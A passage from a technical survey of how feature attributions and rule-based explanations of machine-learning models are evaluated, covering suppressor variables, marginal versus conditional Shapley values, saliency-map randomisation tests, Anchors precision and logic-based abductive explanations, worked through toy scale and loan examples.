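The masked loan model's attributions describe the model and its training data together. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an explanation should be faithful to the model's input-output function, its internal steps, or the relation between the features and the target (the real quantity the model predicts, such as whether a borrower repays). An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, even when the model only adds two numbers and its predictions are always correct.

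### Suppressor variables

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Let Y be the target, X₂ a feature independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂ the other feature. The best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, because the X₂ terms cancel and leave Y.

A faulty scale would behave like this. Suppose its pan holds either nothing or a 1 kg weight. On half the days the scale reads half a kilo too low, and on the other half it reads half a kilo too high. X₁ is the reading, and X₂ is the correction to add to it, which someone records in a log. The four combinations are equally likely:

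| True weight Y | Correction X₂ | Reading X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the correction to the reading always gives the true weight, but the correction alone doesn't help predict whether there is a weight on the pan. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves predictions by letting the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts the patient's blood pressure for age.

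In the first row of the table, the model's output is 1. With a baseline of 0 for both features, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature 1/2, because the model is a plain sum. Deleting either the reading or the correction halves the output, which matches the attribution, so its infidelity under single deletions is 0, the best possible score. An attribution of (1, 0), with all the credit for the reading, has an infidelity of 1/4. The first attribution therefore scores better, even though it gives half the credit to the correction, which is unrelated to the target.

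Deleting the correction changes the log entry but not the reading, which never happens on the real scale. If the scale's error changes, the reading moves by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues note that the output is statistically independent of X₂, and question what it means to say that such a model "uses" the feature.

### The statistical association property

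They propose a minimum standard for attributions, an idea that also appears in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). A method has the statistical association property if it marks a feature as important only when that feature is associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y,

where eⱼ is the attribution of feature j. Haufe and colleagues regard this as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.

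They argue from how people use attributions. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model after seeing age ranked among the most important features, and a researcher who doesn't know this may report age as a risk factor. In hiring, credit for a protected attribute such as sex could mean either that the model exploits it or that the model subtracts its influence from other features, which makes the output less dependent on sex.

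*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for how popular methods treat a suppressor. In its data, the first feature is the target plus noise, the second feature, the suppressor, is only noise, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noises. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the first feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

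Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all gave the suppressor credit. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also changed it. So did pixel flipping, a deletion test that researchers use to measure faithfulness, assign it importance. The metric thus shares the property that Wilming and colleagues object to in the methods. A few approaches gave the suppressor exactly zero, among them Pattern and FIRM. The scale shows the same split:

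| Measure | Reading | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, first row, baseline 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Permutation importance: rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pattern: covariance of the feature with the output | 1/4 | 0 |
| FIRM: standard deviation of the mean output given the feature | 0.35 | 0 |

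Pattern and FIRM succeed because they use the joint distribution of the features, which a method given only the function cannot do. Suppose X₁ and X₂ were instead the independent weights of two parcels and Y was their total. The best model would again be X₁ + X₂, and a method given only this function would again return (1/2, 1/2) for two half-kilo parcels. This time, both features are associated with the target.

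Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate a weakness of the property itself with a product of two features. If X₁ and X₂ are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X₁ × X₂, neither feature alone is associated with Y, though together they determine it. Read literally, the property forbids crediting either feature. This makes it a doubtful requirement for models in which features interact, and Haufe and colleagues use only linear models in their examples. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the Pattern approach to non-linear models, but a measure that considers features one at a time would still miss the product.

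### Reasons to credit the suppressor

Crediting the correction is right as an account of the model, because the function is X₁ + X₂ and changing X₂ changes the output. A developer deciding which inputs to stop collecting needs to know this. Without the log, a weight on a low-reading day and an empty pan on a high-reading day would give the model the same input. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) takes this view of attributions in general, holding that a positive attribution weight implies only that a feature is useful to that particular model.

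In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between these aims depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the attribution should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any one fitted model, since many others might predict equally well, so the attribution should be true to the data.

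This answers the objection that crediting a suppressor is simply an error, but it doesn't help the doctor or the researcher in the earlier example, who want to learn about the disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses. They object that people then use the results for purposes that also require knowledge of the data.

### Marginal and conditional removal

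For Shapley values, the choice between the model and the data enters through the treatment of absent features. Let S be the set of features whose values are known. Marginal removal fills in the others from the data without regard to the known values, while conditional removal uses only values that occur together with them:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

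Here x_S denotes the known feature values and X_rest the random values of the other features. Chen and colleagues call the two versions interventional and observational. Both versions give the same result when the features are independent.

On the scale they disagree. For the first row, with a reading of 0.5 and a correction of 0.5, the average outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
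|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| reading | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| correction | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal removal, knowing the correction adds 1/2 in either order and knowing the reading adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for the correction, which is the suppressor, and 0 for the reading. The reading gets 0 because marginal removal gives each feature in a linear model its coefficient times its distance from the average, and this reading is average. With conditional removal, whichever feature comes second adds 1/2, so each gets 1/4, because the two together determine the weight and neither is enough alone.

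Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the correct definition. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, no matter how the real features affect one another. Measuring a number's effect therefore means setting it by hand and letting the other inputs vary as they usually do, without conditioning on the value just set, which gives the marginal average.

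They support this with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, half the bank's customers have an income, and the same half have savings. For a customer with both, the output is 1/2 above average. Marginal removal attributes all of this to income. Conditional removal attributes 1/4 to income and 1/4 to savings, because a customer who has savings must also have an income. The conditional result is wrong as an account of the model's function, since the model never uses savings.

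*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues the opposite. Marginal removal combines feature values that never occur together, and the model's output for such inputs may be meaningless. In the scale example, it combines a reading of 1.5 with a correction of 0.5, for a total of 2 kg, though the pan never holds more than 1 kg. The paper also warns that marginal removal can hide an implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. If the feature the bank ignores were ethnicity instead of savings, and it matched income exactly, marginal removal would give ethnicity zero credit. Conditional removal would show that the decisions follow ethnic lines, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the model uses ethnicity directly.

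Chen and colleagues tested both versions in the settings that had motivated them. In the loan experiment, a model predicted default on LendingClub loans, and applicants reduced their predicted risk by moving up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, and a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how far the log-odds move when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal removal identifies which features to move to the average to lower this model's prediction, but it is weak evidence that marginal removal would serve applicants better in general.

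In the other setting, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the model left out. But marginal removal also did better when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

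Being "true to the data" is therefore different from having the statistical association property. Conditional removal shares credit among correlated features, which helped in the gene search, but it can still give credit to a suppressor, as the 1/4 on the scale shows and as Wilming and colleagues found in their own example.

Martin and Haufe show how misleading the result can be. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

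G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Conditional Shapley values for predicting Y tend to be negative when C is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. In fact breakfast explains part of the glucose reading. After a breakfast with C = 60, the expected reading without diabetes is 109, so a reading of 135 is suspicious. After one with C = 110 it is 129, and 135 is unremarkable. The negative credit correctly describes how a good prediction changes, but it is wrong as a claim about the causes of diabetes.

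Their remedy, cc-Shapley, measures a feature's association with the target while setting the other known features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level by hand breaks its link to breakfast and to diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. In the scale example, the same calculation gives 1/4 to the reading and 0 to the correction. These values don't add up to 1/2, the amount by which the output exceeds its average, so cc-Shapley lacks a property for which many people choose Shapley values. It also requires causal knowledge, which observational data alone generally cannot provide.

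### Randomising the model's weights

The removal methods need only the model's outputs. Other methods, especially for images, send a signal backwards through the network, so they depend on its internal workings. They show the attribution as a saliency map, a picture in which the bright pixels are the important ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether these maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

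Their parameter randomisation test compares the map from a trained network with the map for the same image after some or all of the network's weights are randomised. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that stays the same after this change cannot show what the network learned. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output down to the input, and in another version they randomised one layer at a time. They measured how similar the maps were in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixels and SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images.

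Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

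Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the sizes of the attributions kept a similar ranking. But when signs were included, their correlation with the original attributions dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Part of the surviving outline comes from the formula, which multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. That zero is correct, because the pixel contributes nothing to the difference in output that the method explains.

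Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers. Gradient maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten digit still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

Randomising the weights changes both the network's function and its internal steps, so a method can pass the test by tracking the function alone. Integrated gradients tracks only the function, since it gives identical attributions for any two networks with the same function. Passing is therefore no evidence that an explanation describes the internal computation. The test also doesn't detect suppressors. If the scale model's weights change from (1, 1) to random values, the attribution (1/2, 1/2) changes too, so the method passes. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat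 the test as necessary but not sufficient.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image shows only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because the rest of the image is blank, and a trained network should respond to it too. Their saliency maps can then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

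To separate the two explanations, they built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the correct label depend only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network, but both pictures with untrained or differently trained networks. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so both methods passed on these tasks. The evidence is example maps from a few artificial tasks, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

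In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a disagreement between two tests of guided backpropagation. The method scored badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they replaced the highest-scoring image regions with blurred patches and measured the fall in the model's output. They found two reasons to distrust the randomisation scores.

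A method that ignores the model and returns fresh noise each time gets a nearly perfect score on the test, because two maps of unrelated random pixels have almost no structural similarity. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on it.

The other is that a partly randomised network still shares much with the original. If the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 image classes after randomising a layer were strongly correlated with the original scores, so similar maps were the right result.

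Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the weights, but they conclude that the test can only detect whether a method responds at all and cannot rank the methods that do. They acknowledge that their own measure, which replaces regions of the image, has the same problems as other deletion tests. The argument about the lower layers doesn't depend on that measure and is enough to rule out treating the lowest similarity as the best result.

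Researchers still use the test, some with these limits in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of the criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. When the classifier and the last block of layers before it were randomised, the correlation with the original maps was 0.37 for Grad-CAM and 0.81 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The SmoothGrad figure fell to 0.32 once several more blocks were randomised. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because much of its map reflects low-level image structure unrelated to what the classifier learned. But most of the network still had its trained weights when the correlation was 0.81, so by Binder and colleagues' argument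 some of that similarity may have been correct.

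## Soundness of rules and feature subsets

We have to interpret an attribution before we can test it, and much of the disagreement in the last two sections comes from that step. A rule needs less interpretation because it is either right or wrong about each input it covers. We can test a rationale the same way if we read it as the rule that the values of the named features are enough to produce the prediction.

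Some researchers measure soundness as the share of inputs on which a rule is right. Others require a logical guarantee with no exceptions, and have used it to check the explanations that LIME, SHAP and Anchors produce. (A later section covers definitions that pair soundness with completeness or let an adversary choose the explanation.)

### Precision and coverage

In formulas, the two scores that Ribeiro and colleagues give an Anchors rule A for an input x are

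precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z meets the conditions of A ],

coverage(A) = Pr[ z meets the conditions of A ],

where z is a random input from a chosen distribution. If all eight inputs of the loan model are equally likely, the possible rules for the approved applicant (1,1,1) include these:

| Conditions for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
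| income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| savings, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income, savings | 1 | 1/4 |
| income, savings, guarantor | 1 | 1/8 |

Adding savings to income removes the rule's only exception, the applicant (1,0,0). Adding the guarantor as well halves the coverage without improving precision. A rule that lists every feature of the applicant always has a precision of 1, so precision alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is good.

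Calculating precision exactly is infeasible for an arbitrary model, so Anchors estimates it from samples. It requires only that Pr[ precision(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ for some small δ. In its simplest form, the search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. On the loan model it would add income first, and then either savings or the guarantor. To limit how often it runs the model, Anchors keeps sampling only the leading rule and its strongest alternative until one is clearly better.

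### Consistency and rule sufficiency

Precision is a property of one rule. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, evaluate a whole explainer, which they treat as a function e that assigns an explanation e(x) to every input x. They use two probabilities, with x′ as a random input:

consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ],

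rule sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ].

They call the second one just "sufficiency". An Anchors rule applies to an input exactly when the input meets the rule's conditions. Substituting this into the second formula gives the formula for precision, so sufficiency and precision are the same quantity for Anchors.

Consistency can differ from rule sufficiency, because a rule may apply to inputs that receive a different explanation. Suppose an explainer gives the reason "steady income" to all approved applicants, "no income" to all applicants without an income, and "no savings and no guarantor" to the remaining applicant, (1,0,0). Everyone who gets the reason "steady income" is approved, so the consistency for these applicants is 1. Their rule sufficiency is only 3/4, because (1,0,0) also has a steady income and the model refuses that applicant.

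Consistency measures how often someone would guess the prediction correctly from the explanation alone, if they knew how often each explanation goes with each prediction and guessed in those proportions. An explainer could therefore reach perfect consistency by giving one meaningless phrase for every approval and another for every refusal.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its attributions sum to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues don't calculate rule sufficiency for either method, because it is unclear which other inputs an attribution applies to. The same problem led Ribeiro and colleagues to move from LIME to rules.

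Both measures depend on how common each kind of input is. Let q be the share of applicants with an income who have neither savings nor a guarantor. The rule "income" has a precision of 1 − q, which is 3/4 when all inputs are equally likely. At a bank where q is 0.04, the same rule for the same model has a precision of 0.96 and passes the usual Anchors threshold of 0.95. If an explainer gives the reason "steady income" to everyone who has one, its consistency for approved applicants is also 1 − q. In Dasgupta and colleagues' example of a program that recognises animals, an explanation that ignores marsupials may be good enough in North America but not in Australia, so users may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting.

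An auditor can estimate consistency only if some applicants share an explanation, because the estimate requires comparing cases that have the same explanation.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

If a rule has no exceptions among all possible inputs, it doesn't matter how common each input is. Research on logic-based explanations starts from this requirement. For an input v, a set S of features is a weak abductive explanation if

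for every input x: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation is a weak abductive explanation from which nobody can remove a feature without losing the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, also writes the condition as a probability,

Pr[ f(x) = f(v), given that x agrees with v on S ] = 1,

with all inputs equally likely. This is a precision of exactly 1. For models with numerical outputs, he replaces "f(x) = f(v)" with "f(x) is within a chosen distance of f(v)".

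A contrastive explanation identifies features whose change could alter the prediction. It is a minimal set Y such that

there is an input x that agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has f(x) ≠ f(v).

For three of the loan applicants, the explanations are as follows:

| Applicant (income, savings, guarantor) | Prediction | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
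| (1,1,1) | approve | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {savings, guarantor} |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {savings, guarantor} | {savings}, {guarantor} |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {income}, {savings, guarantor} | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} |

The abductive explanation for (1,0,0) means that an applicant with no savings and no guarantor is refused, whatever their income. Either contrastive explanation identifies a change that would get this applicant the loan.

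The abductive and contrastive explanations of a prediction determine each other. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For (1,1,1), changing income alone, or savings and the guarantor together, could change the prediction. To guarantee the approval, a rule must prevent both changes, so it has to fix income and either savings or the guarantor.

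*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a very similar model, which accepts loan applicants who are employed and are either male or own property. Alice is employed, but she is not male and owns no property, so the model rejects her. Her abductive explanation is "not male and not an owner". "Not male" alone is a contrastive explanation, because changing only her sex would have got her the loan, and it shows the discrimination more directly. "Not an owner" is also a contrastive explanation, and if the bank told her only that, she wouldn't learn that her sex mattered.

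### Finding an explanation with a solver

The basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which trivially guarantees the prediction. It then tries to drop the features one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with v on the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds one, the algorithm keeps the feature, and otherwise it drops the feature for good. For the applicant (1,1,1), it goes like this:

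| Feature to drop | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | savings, guarantor | (0,1,1) | keep income |
| savings | income, guarantor | none | drop savings |
| guarantor | income | (1,0,0) | keep guarantor |

The algorithm returns {income, guarantor}. If it had tried dropping the guarantor before savings, it would have returned {income, savings}. One pass is enough because fixing fewer features only adds inputs to the search, so a counterexample found early remains valid later. A model with n features therefore needs n searches.

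The solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, so using it requires translating the model into constraints. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint of the form "if these conditions hold, the tree contributes this number". Further constraints add up the contributions for each class, and a final one requires the predicted class not to have the highest total. If the constraints cannot all hold, there is no counterexample.

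Their simplest example uses seven trees, each with a single question, to sort animals into seven classes. For a bear, the model predicts "mammal". The mammal tree gives 0.3615 to an animal that produces milk, and no other class can score more than 0.2853, the bird tree's score for feathers. The algorithm can drop "no feathers" because milk still guarantees that "mammal" scores highest. When it tries to drop milk too, the solver finds a feathered animal that doesn't produce milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so milk has to stay. The algorithm drops every other feature, leaving the explanation "milk, so mammal".

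### Tests of LIME and Anchors

A solver can also check another method's explanation by searching for a counterexample. For a pit viper that the animal model classified as a reptile, Anchors gave an explanation with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the dataset also meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's own explanation for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

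Ignatiev and colleagues ran this check on five datasets about income, loans, reoffending and credit. They trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each with a maximum depth of three, and explained the prediction for every distinct record with LIME and Anchors. LIME requires the number of features to be set in advance, so they used the length of an abductive explanation for the same record.

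| Dataset | LIME: counterexample exists | Anchors: counterexample exists | LIME: correct and minimal | Anchors: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income over $50,000) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending Club (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| North Carolina (reoffending) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

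The remaining explanations were correct but included at least one unnecessary feature.

These numbers make the two methods look worse than they are. Anchors is designed to reach a precision of 0.95, so it allows exceptions, but this test treats a rule with one exception among millions of inputs the same as a rule that is usually wrong. LIME isn't designed to find a sufficient set of features. Still, the results show that a reader shouldn't take either kind of explanation as a guarantee.

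Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) made a fairer test in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, which checks the precision that Anchors reports for its own rules. They trained small neural networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. They then used a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula, and calculated

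precision = (number of inputs that match the rule and get the predicted class) / (number of inputs that match the rule).

Narodytska and colleagues did this for 300 randomly chosen inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The precision computed by counting differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.13 for Lending Club, 0.25 for North Carolina and 0.34 for Adult. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, these gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20, respectively.

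Part of the gap may come from the choice of distribution. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the features in the rule fixed and takes the others from real records, whereas the count gives every combination of values equal weight. As the loan example showed, a rule can have high precision among real customers but lower precision among all combinations. To remove this difference, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also ran Anchors on uniformly sampled data, at its default threshold of 0.95. Anchors still failed to give explanations that were both precise and short, and its explanations often included features that the decision tree had not tested on its way to the prediction. The mismatch in distributions is therefore unlikely to account for all of the errors.

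### Shapley values and irrelevant features

In this literature, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it appears in none. Income is irrelevant to the refusal of the applicant (1,0,0), because having no savings and no guarantor guarantees the refusal. However, if we replace the single baseline with an average over all eight inputs, as SHAP does with data, income gets a nonzero Shapley value of 5/24, while savings and guarantor get −7/24 each. Income gets positive credit because having one counts in the applicant's favour, raising the average output from 3/8 to 3/4.

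The order of the features can also be wrong by this standard. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a model has two features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. The input to explain is (1,1), for which the output is 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees that output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

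| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Adding x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, and adding it second lowers the average by 1/4. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these changes, which is 0, even though x₁ is relevant. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 1/2, and adding it second changes nothing, so the irrelevant feature x₂ has a Shapley value of 1/4, the entire change in the average from adding both features.

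Létoffé and colleagues also built a continuous model in which the relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 1/2, so the misranking doesn't depend on jumps in the model's output. It also occurs in simple models. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched models with three or four yes-or-no features and found several kinds of misranking, which they describe as "not at all uncommon".

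The SHAP software only approximates Shapley values, which adds further error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with exact ones for decision trees on six datasets, using the same uniform distribution for both. The software ranked every pair of features correctly for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. For 70% of the inputs, it ranked at most eight pairs in the wrong order. The models had only six to ten features, so there were at most 45 pairs to rank.

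In a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025) acknowledge that studies have found limitations in SHAP, but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the discoveries that researchers have made with it. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions that rest on SHAP. Others suggest having experts in the field review SHAP's output, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such review error-prone for complex models.

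A better defence is that Shapley values measure something different, namely how much learning a feature's value changes the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva cite an early paper's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. But the axiom behind that statement covers only features that never change the average output, whichever other features are known. In the two-feature model, learning x₂ changes the average from 3/4 to 5/4, so the axiom doesn't require a zero for x₂. The Shapley values are correct as averages of such changes, but they would mislead someone who used them to find which single feature could change the output, because only x₁ could.

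The proposed alternative keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is a weak abductive explanation, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature model, this definition gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the original calculation with a baseline of zeros. It always gives irrelevant features 0, but the values no longer sum to a difference in the model's output.

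Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical rankings and puts most weight on the top three features. Whether they ranked SHAP's scores by absolute size or by signed value, the mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the decision trees. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, so it counts against SHAP only for readers who already want a score that respects relevance.

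### Computational cost

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) recall in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every model. Finding the shortest abductive explanation is even harder.

The check may be much easier in ordinary cases than in the worst case. Marques-Silva compares it with the simplex algorithm for optimisation, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does in practice. The structure of some models also makes the check easy. In the loan model, gaining a feature never turns an approval into a refusal, so we can check whether "income and savings" guarantees approval by setting every other feature to 0 and running the model once.

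Ignatiev and colleagues corrected faulty explanations of boosted trees in under half a second on average for four of the datasets and in 8.3 seconds for German credit. Finding the shortest explanation for a German credit record took 63 seconds. Narodytska and colleagues used neural networks with only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for one of them had 290,000 clauses. These boosted trees and neural networks are tiny compared with a language model such as Steerling-8B.

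In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still regarded the exact check as impractical for complex models. They proposed requiring the guarantee only for a sample of inputs, and did so in their experiments, including the one on handwritten digits. This makes the check fast, but the guarantee no longer covers inputs outside the sample. For example, the rule "income, so approve" will pass if the sample contains nobody who has an income but neither savings nor a guarantor. Cooper and Amgoud show that explanations from samples can also lose a form of coherence, which a later section covers.

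### Long explanations and impossible inputs

An explanation that holds without exception usually needs more conditions than one that allows exceptions. On the German credit dataset, which has 21 features, the abductive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues averaged 9.0 conditions, compared with 2.2 for Anchors. The shortest possible abductive explanations still averaged 6.3.

Part of this length comes from inputs that could never occur. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) explain a prediction that a married salesman earns over $50,000. The abductive explanation consists of his education, occupation, marital status and relationship ("husband"). Marital status is needed only because the solver's search includes unmarried husbands. The same problem affects contrastive explanations. According to one, a different marital status alone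 could change the prediction, but the counterexample behind it is an unmarried husband.

Their remedy is to add background knowledge C and ignore any input that violates it:

for every input x that satisfies C: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

With the rule "every husband is married", the explanation no longer needs marital status. Similarly, every customer with an income at the bank from the first section also has savings, so "income" becomes a complete explanation of an approval.

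Yu and colleagues extract such rules automatically from the training data, keeping only those that have no exceptions in it. A new applicant may still break a rule, so they report which rules each explanation relied on and let a person judge them. They also found that LIME, SHAP and Anchors may do significantly better in audits that exclude impossible inputs. Some of the counterexamples in the 2019 tests therefore probably described people who could not exist.

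Cooper and Amgoud show that constraints can cause a new error. Suppose a model uses only income and refuses everyone without one, and, as before, every customer with an income also has savings. For an applicant with neither, "no savings" guarantees the refusal, because nobody without savings has an income. It therefore counts as an abductive explanation, even though the model never uses savings. In the previous section, conditional removal credited an unused feature in the same way.

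A single decision can have very many such explanations. In a variant of another of their examples, a model copies the verdict of a credit agency, which approves anyone who passes at least ten of twenty checks. For an applicant who passes all twenty, each set of ten checks is an abductive explanation. There are 184,756 such sets, but only the remaining explanation, "the agency approved", describes what the model does.

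Cooper and Amgoud therefore prefer explanations with wide coverage, and reject an explanation if another valid one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. "No income" applies to every applicant that the first model refuses, while "no savings" applies only to those who also lack savings, so only "no income" remains. In the credit agency example, only the agency's verdict remains. Finding these explanations takes more computation, since the search has to compare explanations by the inputs they cover.

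### Guarantees with some exceptions

Another way to shorten explanations is to require a probability of at least some threshold, instead of exactly 1:

Pr[ f(x) = f(v), given that x agrees with v on S ] ≥ threshold.

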